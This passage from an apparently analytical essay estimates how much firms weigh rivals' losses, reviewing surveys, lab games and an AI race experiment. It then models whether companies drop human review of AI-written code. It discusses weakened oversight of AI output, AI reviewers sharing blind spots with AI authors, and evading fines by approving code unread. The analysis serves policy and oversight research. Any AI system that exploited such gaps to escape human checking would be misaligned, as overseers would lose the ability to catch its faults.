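Pay is the easiest to check because the terms are in a contract. The value of a lead is harder to estimate, but it belongs in the payoffs anyway. Any weight that remains after accounting for both may come from taste, selection, or an error in the estimated payoffs.

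Chalub and Souza link spite to selling below cost to drive competitors out of business. This practice shows why the order matters. A company that does this loses money now but hurts its rivals more, so a relative weight estimated from one year's accounts would be high. If the company expects to raise prices once its rivals have gone, it may not care about its standing at all.

Some competitions can't reveal any kind of weight on relative standing. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that when two states divide a good, every gain is relative because a larger share for one leaves a smaller share for the other. If A's and B's payoffs always added up to the same total, the choice that gave A the most would also leave B with the least, so A would make the same choice at every weight.

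## Measuring the relative weight

A single choice bounds a person's relative weight. If someone gives up $1 to make a rival lose $4, their weight is above 0.25, and if they refuse, it is below 0.25. Several such choices with different ratios narrow the range. Nobody seems to have tried this with companies deciding how closely to supervise their AI systems. The evidence comes from surveys about income, games played for small sums and pricing exercises for business students, and only some of it can be converted to λ.

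### Surveys about income

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked American students to choose between having more of something and having more of it than other people. One question offered one week of vacation when others had none, or two weeks when others had four. Choosing the single week means giving up one week so that others have four fewer, which implies a weight above 0.25. Only 20% chose the single week. When the question was about income, 48% preferred a lower income that was higher than other people's. Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the survey in France and found mostly similar results.

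A single question shows only whether the weight a person puts on relative income is above or below one threshold, so *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2001) asked 325 students at the University of Costa Rica seven questions. The students picked the society in which an imagined grandchild would be most content. In society A, the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month and the average income was 360,000. In society B, the average was 240,000, and the grandchild's income fell from 300,000 to 200,000 over the seven questions. A student who still picked B at 270,000 was giving up 30,000 to lower the average by 120,000, which implies a weight above 0.25.

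Alpizar and colleagues fit two utility functions to the students' answers. One is own income minus a weight times average income, and that weight is λ with the average person in place of a rival. Its mean was 0.40 after they dropped the 13.5% of students whose answers were inconsistent. The other function uses the ratio of the two incomes, and its parameter is not a λ.

| Relative weight | Share of students |
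|---|---|
| Below 0 | 22% |
| 0 to 0.125 | 22% |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 4% |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | 10% |
| 0.45 to 0.83 | 12% |
| Above 0.83 | 31% |

Few students had a relative weight near the mean. If the students were companies deciding once whether to cut oversight, 57% would cut it at a tipping weight of 0.125 and 35% would cut it at 0.67. So a fivefold error in the tipping weight would change the prediction for only about a fifth of them.

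The top group may not have been weighing relative standing against income, though. In the last question, the grandchild earned a third less in society B than in society A, and in both societies earned one sixth less than the average. The shortfall in colones was smaller in B, so a very high weight could justify choosing it, but it seems likelier that many of these students picked B every time. Alpizar and colleagues suggest that some students followed a rule, either to save effort or because they liked to think of themselves as people who do or don't care about status. Without the top group, the mean weight would be about 0.17.

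The weight also depended on what the students were comparing. It averaged 0.50 for cars and 0.51 for housing, but 0.37 for insurance and 0.36 for vacation, which are harder for other people to see. If companies are like the students in this respect, they may care more about a rival's market share, which the trade press reports, than about its repair bills.

The relative weight may also depend on wealth. *Who cares about relative deprivation?* (2010) finds that in Malawi, one of the world's poorest countries, relative deprivation is not the main concern for most people in the sample, but it is for those who are comparatively well off.

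### Games in which people paid to get ahead

Players in a laboratory game can lose real money, whereas survey respondents give up nothing when they choose a lower income. In *Some descriptive aspects of two-person non-zero-sum games. II*, Minas, Scodel and colleagues (1960) reported on a game called H4, which has the same structure as A and B's decision. Each cell gives the player's payoff and then the partner's.

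| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting lowers the player's payoff by 1 and the partner's by 3. Someone who defects therefore has a weight above 1/3, regardless of what they expect from the partner. At least one player defected in 72% of plays, so between 36% and 72% of individual choices were defections, depending on how often both players defected.

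*Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026), an essay that reassesses these experiments, takes the result as early evidence that people care about relative payoffs. It acknowledges that some players may have been confused, since early laboratories did not routinely check whether players understood the rules. Confusion is a bigger problem than the essay allows, because if every player had chosen by coin toss, at least one would have defected in 75% of plays, which is very close to what happened.

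The results of a slightly different game are harder to attribute to confusion. *Competitor Orientation* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1996) describes an experiment that Scodel and colleagues ran in 1959. (This is J. Scott Armstrong, a marketing researcher, not the Armstrong of the enmity model.) Defecting against a cooperator left the player's own payoff unchanged and lowered the partner's by 2, while defecting against a defector lowered the player's payoff by 1 and the partner's by 3. Over many rounds, mutual defection was more common than mutual cooperation in 20 of the 22 pairs. Players choosing by coin toss would almost never produce that result. But it doesn't give a clean bound on λ either, because any weight above zero justifies defecting against a cooperator, and in a repeated game players may also defect to punish a partner.

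The 2026 essay adds a model in which players mind only being behind, which makes H4 an assurance game, as it did for A and B. If players lose one point for each point they are behind, cooperation spreads when more than half the population starts out cooperating and dies out when fewer do. The model can explain why defection persists, but not why anyone would choose 3 points for themselves and 1 for their partner over 4 each. That choice, which *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* finds most telling, requires a weight on being ahead.

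In some games, choices that look like attempts to win are weak evidence of a wish to win. In one that Messick and Thorngate ran in 1967, also described by Armstrong and Collopy, players got 8 each if both chose black and 5 each if both chose red. If they chose differently, red got 2 and black got 1. About a third of choices were red when players saw only their own earnings. When they also saw their partner's, almost 90% of their last 20 choices were red. Only red can put a player ahead, but red also earns more against a partner who chooses red. A player who cares only about their own earnings should therefore choose red if the chance that their partner will do so is above 60%. Seeing the partner's earnings clearly changed behavior, but the choices put no bound on λ.

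Halevy, Chou and colleagues (2010), in *Relative deprivation and intergroup competition*, used a game between two groups that separates the motives better. Each member could pay into a pool that helped their own group, or into one that also harmed the other group. The choice between pools changed only what happened to the other group. In the first experiment with this game, players paid almost exclusively into the harmless pool. When Halevy and colleagues put one group at a disadvantage, its members paid substantially more into the harmful pool. They did so whether the other group or bad luck had caused the disadvantage, so revenge can't be the whole explanation.

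The intergroup game gives the sign of the weight but not its size. Harming the other group cost nothing extra, so any weight above zero was enough to favor doing it. The results suggest that the weight is near zero or negative for most people who aren't behind, and positive for some who are. If so, A and B would be more likely to cut oversight after the other does than to cut it first.

Charging people to harm others would show how much weight they put on relative standing. Berger, Diekmann and Wehrli (2024) ran an online experiment with 2,114 people in the United States using the "joy-of-destruction game", in which players could pay to destroy part of another player's winnings. They wanted to see how frustration varies with people's chances of rising in status, but the price of destruction divided by the amount destroyed also gives a bound on λ.

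### Managers setting a price

Armstrong and Collopy's own exercises come closer to A's decision. Their 1,016 subjects were mostly MBA students, almost all with full-time work experience. Each played a marketing manager choosing between a low price and a high one, given five-year profit forecasts. Some saw only their own company's profits. The others also saw a competitor's, in a version called either "harm" or "beat".

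| What subjects saw | Low price: own profit, rival's ($m) | High price: own profit, rival's ($m) | Chose the low price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit only | 40 | 80 | 14% of 65 |
| "Harm" | 40, −100 | 80, 40 | 34% of 139 |
| "Beat" | 40, 20 | 80, 160 | 60% of 60 |

In both "harm" and "beat", the low price costs the company $40 million and the rival $140 million, so choosing it implies a weight above 0.29. When given no information about a rival, 14% still chose the low price, which gives a rough estimate of how many people choose it for other reasons, such as carelessness or imagined competitors.

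The λ formula predicts the same share in both versions, since c and d are the same. The difference between 34% and 60% suggests that position matters. In "harm" the company is ahead at either price, while in "beat" only the low price puts it ahead. But the pattern reversed when the forecast covered 20 years, with 45% choosing the low price in "harm" and 30% in "beat". Across all the versions, between 25% and 60% of subjects acted as if their weight was above 0.29, and neither "harm" nor "beat" consistently produced more of them.

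The subjects might have hoped that a weakened rival would bring higher profits after the forecast ended. To rule this out, Armstrong and Collopy asked subjects to judge past pricing decisions instead. Subjects chose which of two managers to promote, one who had set a low price and one who had set a high price in comparable regions, and learned that all the competitors were still in business. The low-price manager was chosen by 40% of subjects in "harm" and 51% in "beat". When subjects also learned that the two divisions were worth the same, 43% overall chose the low-price manager.

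Later profit therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, but some of these subjects may have been rewarding apparent skill. An employer deciding on a promotion may sensibly judge a manager against the competition, and someone who earned twice as much as the rival can look more capable than someone who earned half as much.

The weight also varied with what the subjects had read and studied. One group read an article recommending that companies cut prices early to build volume and lower their costs faster than competitors. In this group, 59% chose the less profitable option, compared with 45% of those who hadn't read it. The share was 38% among students just starting the management programme and 55% among those who had taken courses in strategic planning, though the groups did not all get the same mix of exercises. One subject, a former consultant, wrote, "I would definitely pay to harm my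 competitors," though the profits were imaginary.

### The AI race experiment

Among these experiments, only *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* concerns AI. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people for it through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people. The players in each pair ran rival companies and chose safe or unsafe development each round. The table gives the player's points for the round, then the opponent's.

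| | Opponent safe | Opponent unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

An unsafe move took the player one and a half steps forward instead of one. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie gave each player 50. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had made unsafe moves half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

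Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, committing to them publicly before collecting the data. They expected more safe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected a separate test of players' taste for risk to predict their choices. Players chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and the test did not predict their choices.

The share was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%. The researchers added this treatment after seeing the first results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. The treatments do not differ significantly after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

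The researchers chose the analyses behind the rivalry findings after their predictions had failed, so these findings are exploratory. The clearest one concerns the opponent's last move. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose unsafe development were 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In a fuller version, they were 1.9 times as high for a player who had just played safe. In the preregistered type of model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall than others, the figure was only 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

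The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe development by 26%, so falling behind went with more risk-taking. This result is barely significant, and it stops being significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. For a player who had just played unsafe, the same estimates imply that each step of lead instead raised the odds of another unsafe move by roughly 20%.

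Even a strong effect of position would not have revealed a relative weight, because catching up also raised a player's own expected payoff. Suppose the maximum risk is 60%, the tenth round is certain to be the last, and the opponent will play safe. Both players have played safe so far, except that one made a single unsafe move and is half a step ahead.

- The player who is behind expects 9.6 points from playing safe and 57.3 from playing unsafe, because an unsafe move brings a tie and half the prize.
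- The player who is ahead expects 104.7 points from playing safe and 99.3 from playing unsafe, because the prize is already won and an unsafe move only adds risk.

Someone who puts zero weight on relative standing would therefore take the risk when behind and avoid it when ahead. Within a round, an unsafe move raises the player's score by 1.4 points and lowers the opponent's by 0.4, so concern for relative standing doesn't have to outweigh any loss to the player. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies spread according to what they earn. It reproduces the broad pattern across treatments without any concern for relative standing.

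### An experiment that would identify λ

To measure λ, an experiment has to vary a choice's effect on the rival while keeping its effect on the player the same. The simplest way is to offer the player a list of trades that each cost them £1.

| Cost to the player | Loss to the rival | Accepting implies a weight above |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £10 | 0.1 |
| £1 | £4 | 0.25 |
| £1 | £2 | 0.5 |
| £1 | £1.25 | 0.8 |

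Someone who accepts the top two trades and refuses the others has a weight between 0.25 and 0.5. The money should be real and the two people should never meet again, so that nobody pays for a reputation or a later advantage. Some players should see the same list with the money taken from the experimenter's budget instead of from another person. Anyone who pays to destroy that money is confused or enjoys destroying things, and the share of players who do so shows how much of the main result to discount.

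The list should come in two versions, one for players who start well behind the rival and another for players who start well ahead. If no trade changes who is ahead, the answers give separate weights on being behind and being ahead. The distinction matters because the weight on being ahead determines who cuts oversight first.

The same principle would work inside the AI race. A computer could play the opponent's moves from a fixed script, while a real person received the opponent's winnings. The experimenter would change only the rate at which that person's points convert to money. A player who cares only about their own earnings would play the same way at every rate, since neither the prize nor the opponent's moves would have changed. If players made unsafe choices more often when that person had more money to lose, that would be evidence of concern for relative standing.

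With enough choices, λ can be estimated as the ratio of two effects. Suppose that adding £1 to the rival's loss raises the log-odds of a harmful choice by 0.2, and adding £1 to the player's own cost lowers them by 0.8. Then λ is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Lehmann's shopping-mall survey could yield a λ because it varied the two stores' sales separately.

Suitable evidence is harder to find for real companies, because whatever hurts B usually brings business to A. Insurance could separate B's loss from A's gain. Suppose B buys a policy that repays most of what it loses when customers leave. A's cut then costs B $1 million instead of $4 million and still costs A $1 million, so A has no reason to cut at any weight below 1. If A had dropped its review to get ahead of B, it should now bring the review back. If it doesn't, it probably had another reason.

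### From students to companies and states

Several of the trades described above happen to have similar thresholds, so the shares of people who accepted them can be compared.

| Who chose | What they gave up | Accepting implies a weight above | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| American students (Solnick and Hemenway) | Vacation | 0.25 | 20% |
| Costa Rican students (Alpizar and colleagues) | A grandchild's vacation | 0.22 | 49% |
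| Costa Rican students (Alpizar and colleagues) | A grandchild's income | 0.25 | 52% |
| Players of H4 (Minas and colleagues) | Game payoffs | 0.33 | 36% to 72% |
| Business students, "harm" (Armstrong and Collopy) | A company's profit | 0.29 | 34% |
| Business students, "beat" (Armstrong and Collopy) | A company's profit | 0.29 | 60% |

The thresholds barely differ, but the share who accepted ranges from a fifth to more than half. That share evidently depends heavily on who is choosing, what they are comparing and how the question is worded, so applying any one of these figures to a software company would be a mistake.

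The use of student subjects may not be the main problem. Armstrong and Collopy cite a study by Corfman and Lehmann, who gave an advertising version of the prisoner's dilemma to executives and students and found no substantial difference between them. The effect of strategy courses suggests that people who go on to run companies may care more about rivals than the average student does. Paying people only for their own results may not remove their concern for relative standing. Griffith and Rust found that MBA students setting prices still seemed to care how they did against competitors, even though their pay depended only on profit and they were told to maximize it.

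Companies may also put less weight on relative standing than a student who gives up a hypothetical $40 million, because other people can block or reverse a company's decision. Dropping a code review usually requires several people to agree, including some who are responsible for the budget, and an owner who notices the loss can reverse the decision.

Armstrong and Collopy drew some direct evidence about firms from interviews that the economist Robert Lanzillotti carried out at 20 large American corporations, mostly between 1948 and 1951. Market share was the main pricing goal at nine of them, and six of those nine stated no profit goal. This shows that large firms do set competitive goals, but not how much weight they put on relative standing. A firm may pursue market share because it expects profit to follow, and the interviews don't record how much profit it would have given up to take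 a given amount from a rival.

In another study they cite, researchers arranged for the average prices of food stores in four American cities to be published. Shoppers hardly reacted, but the stores responded to one another and prices fell by about 2%. Like the players who could see their partner's earnings, the stores competed harder once they could see how they compared. But they may have been trying to avoid losing customers, so this result too is consistent with a weight of zero.

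No comparable measurement exists for states. Researchers can survey citizens, as Yeung and Quek did, about whether they want to gain more than a foreign partner, but governments negotiate the treaties. They make few such decisions, and those decisions differ in much more than the rival's payoff.

For a company that nobody has tested, the evidence is compatible with any weight from zero to nearly one. The list of trades would narrow that range fairly cheaply if the participants were the managers who decide how much AI-written work their staff review, and the trades came out of their own bonuses.

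## A worked case: dropping human review of AI-written code

Some organizations have already made the choice that A and B face. StrongDM, which uses AI agents to build its software, instructs them that code "must not be reviewed by humans". The Debian project and the software-security group OWASP require human review of every change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes both policies and notes that much of the debate rests on vendors' claims and anecdotes.

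To put figures on the case, suppose A and B each employ 50 engineers who cost $200,000 a year apiece. AI agents write the code, an AI reviewer checks every change, and an engineer then reads it. A company that drops human review leaves the AI reviewer with the last word. The three quantities then break down as follows:

- Own cost (c) is what the extra faults cost A in repairs, refunds and lost customers, less the reviewers' time it saves and the business it wins by releasing sooner.
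- Rival loss (d) is the business B loses to A, plus what B gives up in lower prices to keep its other customers.
- Shared harm (h) is damage to things both companies depend on, such as open-source code and customers' trust in AI-written software.

### What A saves

Reviewers' time is the easiest item to price, but estimates vary widely. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, cites a figure of 10% to 15% of working hours at large organisations, which would be worth $1 million to $1.5 million a year to A. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a multinational software company, and the median respondent spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. On a 40-hour week, that would be worth $1.5 million to $2.5 million a year to A. They sampled only people who had recently commented on code, which leaves out engineers who review nothing.

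A may not save all of this time. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, 2026) studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer. Reviews of human-written changes became faster, but the projects received many more changes, and those from bots took longer to review. People in these projects kept reviewing code, so the study doesn't measure what a company saves by stopping human review. But it suggests that A would save less if its engineers still had to deal with what the AI reviewer flagged.

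Engineers also learn about the code from review, and they would lose that if it were dropped. The loss may be shrinking, since half of the developers Newman and colleagues asked said review had become less useful for learning new approaches, while 28% disagreed.

### What the extra faults cost

The most direct evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a business-software company that had set out to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer rose 2.09-fold by April 2026. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

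A could still have fault losses. People at this company still reviewed two thirds of the changes, although only 21% of changes drew a written comment, down from 39%. A company's losses also depend on the total number of faults, and reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold because there were so many more changes. He and colleagues point out that counting reversals misses defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Their data don't include the cost of faults or any information about competitors, so we can't use them to estimate c or d.

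Tests of AI reviewers help show how many more faults would get through. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on past code changes that each contained a bug people had since confirmed. On open-source code, the best reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting the change and 64.2% of those found only afterwards.

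Suppose A's new code contains 100 bugs and its engineers catch 50. The AI reviewer misses 35.8% of the other 50, so about 18 bugs get through both reviews. Without the engineers, the AI also misses 20.4% of the bugs they would have caught, which lets through another 10. Dropping human review therefore raises the number of bugs that reach customers from about 18 to about 28.

If A started without an AI reviewer, 50 bugs would get through. Replacing the engineers with an AI would reduce that to 28, and keeping both would reduce it to 18. The improvement would come from adding the AI reviewer, which A could do without dropping human review.

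The AI reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on proprietary code, which could roughly double the 10 extra bugs. Yang and colleagues also took their open-source bugs from changes made between 2015 and 2026, so many of them are in code that people wrote. A count of bugs also doesn't measure their cost. The AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs, so the ones they miss may cost less than average.

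An AI reviewer may do worse on code from a model like itself. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes measuring this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the author's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. Suppose one change in ten contains a flaw, and the reviewer misses 20% of flaws from elsewhere. If it did equally well on the author's flaws, 2% of changes would let one through. If it shared the author's blind spots and missed half of them, the ratio would be 2.5 and the figure would be 5%. Studies of pairs of models point this way, but Ghanem treats the effect across a whole development process as a hypothesis still to be tested. (A flaw that the same model writes into both companies' products doesn't belong in h, because A's review would never have removed it from B's code.)

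Even after an outage, people may disagree about whether AI was responsible. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Amazon had internally linked a run of incidents partly to AI-assisted changes and planned to require senior engineers to approve them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI, none involved AI-written code, and it had no such approval rule. Anyone estimating c from these outages would first have to decide which account to use.

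### What the rival loses

None of these studies measures how much business a company loses when its rival stops reviewing code. The nearest evidence is on whether faster coding brings in users at all. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that AI coding tools raised coding activity by 180% but releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

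Human review is one of the bottlenecks between writing code and releasing it, so a company that dropped it might release much more. Demirer and colleagues don't separate review from the other bottlenecks, so they can't say how much more. If total use isn't growing, the customers A wins probably come from competitors such as B, which would raise d. But the share of new apps with hardly any users also rose, so extra releases may win few customers. The study doesn't cover enterprise software, where long contracts could make customers slower to switch.

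The amount of business A wins affects both c and d. Suppose the extra faults cost A $5 million, A saves $1.5 million of reviewers' time, and B loses $1.60 for every dollar of business A wins (a dollar in customers and 60 cents in price cuts). Leaving shared harm aside, A's concern for its standing can change its decision only if it wins between $1.35 million and $3.5 million of business. Below that range, dropping review costs A more than it costs B, and above it, A makes money by dropping review.

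### What both companies lose

In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reports of security bugs. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) reports that AI-generated submissions had reduced the share of valid reports to about 5% by July 2025. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) calls this kind of problem a tragedy of the commons, because the people who generate the material benefit while others spend time checking it. A and B would both suffer if A's agents sent poor fixes to an open-source library that both companies use and its maintainers fell behind on real faults.

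This evidence supports a positive h but doesn't show how large it is. Curl's problem came from people submitting bug reports, not from a company ceasing to review its own product. Poor submissions would keep arriving even if A kept its review, and h includes only the harm that A's cut adds. Much of the burden falls on maintainers, and it enters A's calculation only once it damages something that A and B use.

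### Three illustrative calculations

The figures in this table are illustrative, in millions of dollars a year. They show how the same decision can look in three different markets.

| | Middle case | Customers switch easily | Customers want reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from extra faults | 5 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Reviewers' time saved | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Business A wins | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Own cost, c | 1 | 0.2 | 3 |
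| Rival loss, d | 4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Shared harm, h | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tipping weight, (c + h)/(d + h) | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Loss to each company if both cut | 7 | 6.2 | 10.5 |

The last row assumes that each cut adds its own shared harm. If customers switch easily, A would drop its review even if it valued a one-dollar loss to B at four cents. A would have to value that loss at more than 91 cents to drop its review in a market where customers want reliability. A race to drop review would do the most damage in the reliability market, but it is also least likely to start there.

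Existing measurements are consistent with a company's relative weight being anywhere from zero to nearly one. Even with that range, we can expect almost any company with some rivalry to cut review in the second market, and very few to cut it in the third, but we can't predict what companies will do in the middle case.

### How fragile the answer is

In the middle case, c is 1, a loss of 5 minus a saving of 4. If the true loss is 4.5, just 10% lower, c falls by half to 0.5. The tipping weight falls less steeply, from 0.40 to 0.30, because some of the harm is shared. With no shared harm, it would also fall by half, from 0.25 to 0.125.

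| Input to the middle case | Value ($m) | Tipping weight if this input is 10% lower or higher | Value at which the tipping weight reaches zero ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from extra faults | 5 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 3 |
| Business A wins from B | 2.5 | 0.47 to 0.33 | 4.5 |
| Reviewers' time saved | 1.5 | 0.43 to 0.37 | 3.5 |
| B's price cuts | 1.5 | 0.41 to 0.39 | None |
| Shared harm | 1 | 0.39 to 0.41 | None |

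If every input is off by 10% and the errors all push the tipping weight in the same direction, it could come out as low as 0.19 or as high as 0.64. With errors of 20%, the range is 0 to 0.91, which covers almost every possible answer.

For small errors, a dollar's error in c moves the tipping weight by 1/(d + h). A dollar's error in h moves it 1 − λ* times as far, and a dollar's error in d moves it λ* times as far in the opposite direction. When the tipping weight is below 1, c is therefore the most important quantity to get right. In the market where customers switch easily, overestimating the fault losses by about 4% is enough to make cutting look unprofitable for A when it would make money.

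Estimates also go out of date quickly. Across all the open-source bugs that Yang and colleagues used, the best AI reviewer caught 47.7% with a February 2026 model and 71.9% with a July model, so the share it missed fell from 52.3% to 28.1%. If A's fault losses fell in the same proportion, they would drop from $5 million to $2.7 million. That would make c −1.3, and A would gain by dropping its review even with $1 million of shared harm. The improvement in AI review alone would have lowered the tipping weight from 0.40 to zero in five months.

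### When review ends without any rivalry

If c + h is zero or less, A drops its review even if it doesn't care how B does. Monperrus argues that companies have already reached this point for routine changes, because AI review keeps improving while human review costs as much as ever. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible. He draws on existing studies and doesn't estimate the losses from faults that would get through, so he gives reasons to think c is negative but doesn't measure it.

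The error rate can determine whether skipping review saves time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which 5% of items are wrong. A full check takes 27 minutes and skipping it loses an expected 30, so c, the net time lost by skipping, is 3 minutes. If the expected loss is proportional to the error rate and a check always takes 27 minutes, an error rate of 4% would reduce the loss to 24 minutes and c to −3. At the 5% error rate, where the two options nearly tie, 54% of AI reviewers checked every line.

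Within one company, c may be negative for some changes and positive for others. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that had put more than 331,000 changes into use without waiting for a human reviewer. Developers reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. The system accepts only changes it rates as low-risk, so much of the difference probably comes from which changes it handles. But experts examined the incidents and judged that human review would not have caught any of them, which is better evidence that c is low for these changes.

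Adams and colleagues give an example in which Meta's risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose A's fault losses are concentrated in the same way, while its savings and B's losses are spread evenly over all changes. Leaving shared harm aside, the middle case then splits in two:

| | Riskiest 10% of changes | Other 90% | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses from extra faults ($m) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
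| Time saved and business won ($m) | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Own cost, c ($m) | 2.6 | −1.6 | 1 |
| Rival loss, d ($m) | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4 |
| Tipping weight | 6.5 | None needed | 0.25 |

A would stop reviewing the safer 90% even if it gave no weight to its relative standing, and it would keep reviewing the riskiest 10% at any weight below 1. The overall tipping weight of 0.25 applies only if A must keep or drop the whole review.

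Reviewers can also stop checking before their company decides whether to drop review. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026, ICML) models a worker who weighs the effort of a task against the personal reward for getting it right. The employer loses more from a mistake than the worker does. In the main example, a person succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The paper's formulas imply that a fairly efficient worker who is poor at spotting AI errors does the task by hand at those rates, but gives it to the AI and checks nothing if the AI's success rate rises to 67%. The success rate on the task then falls from 75% to 67%.

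This model has no rival, and its payoffs are not a software company's costs, so we can't take c or d from it. It does show why A should find out how much its engineers check, since c could be negative if they approve changes without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues describe how careless review might get worse. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals reward output that is easy to approve, which makes careful review even less likely. They do not estimate what this would cost a company.

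A fall in human review is therefore weak evidence of rivalry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI authorship. For contributors it classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. But the rate for these contributors was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the paper's methods detected any AI-written changes, so part of the difference came from who they were or how they worked.

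### Reporting a tipping weight

1. **Start with the sign of c.** Say whether the cut would cost the company money or make it money, and how certain that is. If c + h could be zero or less, say so before giving any tipping weight.
2. **Give a range.** Recalculate the tipping weight with the lowest and highest plausible inputs. Averaging the results would hide the cases in which rivalry plays no part.
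3. **Name the input that drives the range, and how to measure it.** For A this is the loss from extra faults. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. A could use the same method to count the errors that its engineers catch and its AI reviewer misses, and then estimate what those errors would have cost.
4. **Describe the cut.** State which changes would lose their review, which AI reviewer would remain, the date of the estimate and whether the payoffs include later profits.

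If each input could be off by up to 20%, A's report for the middle case might read: "Ending human review of all changes would probably cost us about $1 million a year, but the result could range from a gain of $0.8 million to a loss of $2.8 million. Our best estimate of the tipping weight is 0.40, with a range from 0 to 0.91. The range depends mainly on what the extra faults would cost, which we have not yet measured."

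## Changing the tipping weight by policy or agreement

Suppose A and B both have a relative weight of 0.4. If dropping its code reviews costs a company $1 million and its rival $4 million, the tipping weight is 0.25, so both will drop them. To prevent this, a regulator could try to raise the tipping weight above 0.4. The table shows what several measures would do, with amounts in millions of dollars.

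| Measure | Own cost, c | Rival loss, d | Shared harm, h | Tipping weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fine of 1 on a company that cuts | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Charge of 1 on both companies for each cut | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Compensation of 1 from a company that cuts to its rival | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Companies pool 20% of their payoffs | 1.3 | 3.7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Companies pool half | 1.75 | 3.25 | 0 | 0.54 |
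| Companies pool everything | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |

Owners can also lower the weight itself. The bonus of 1% of A's profit minus 0.5% of B's gave A's manager a weight of 0.5 on B's profit. If the contract instead subtracted 0.5% of the average profit of 20 rivals, the weight on B's profit would be 0.025, and a cut in oversight that hurt B alone would shrink the manager's bonus. The contract would still screen out industry-wide luck.

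### Fines and liability

A fine of t adds to the own cost and leaves the rival's loss alone, so

λ* = (c + t)/d

A fine of $1 million doubles the tipping weight to 0.5. The fine needed to deter a company with weight λ is λd − c, which is $0.6 million at a weight of 0.4 and $3 million at a weight of 1.

Compensation raises the ratio more per dollar because it also reduces the rival's loss. The ratio becomes (c + t)/(d − t), and $1.5 million is enough to bring it to 1. But B would profit from accusing A falsely, and the more B minds A's success, the more it would value taking A's money.

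The main objection to a fine is that A could evade it by keeping its engineers on the approval screen and letting them approve everything unread. If the regulator catches only one cut in five, the fine has to be $5 million to have the same effect as a $1 million fine that A is certain to pay. Planting known errors in the code would raise the chance of catching A, since engineers who don't read the code won't find them.

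A fine can also hold back useful automation. In the worked case, when A's code changes were split by risk, A gained $1.6 million a year by ending review of the safest 90%. A larger fine on every unreviewed change would make A give up that money. Even without a fine, A would keep reviewing the riskiest 10% at any weight below 1. A fine is therefore hard to justify for a company that can divide its review this way, unless faults also hurt people outside the two companies.

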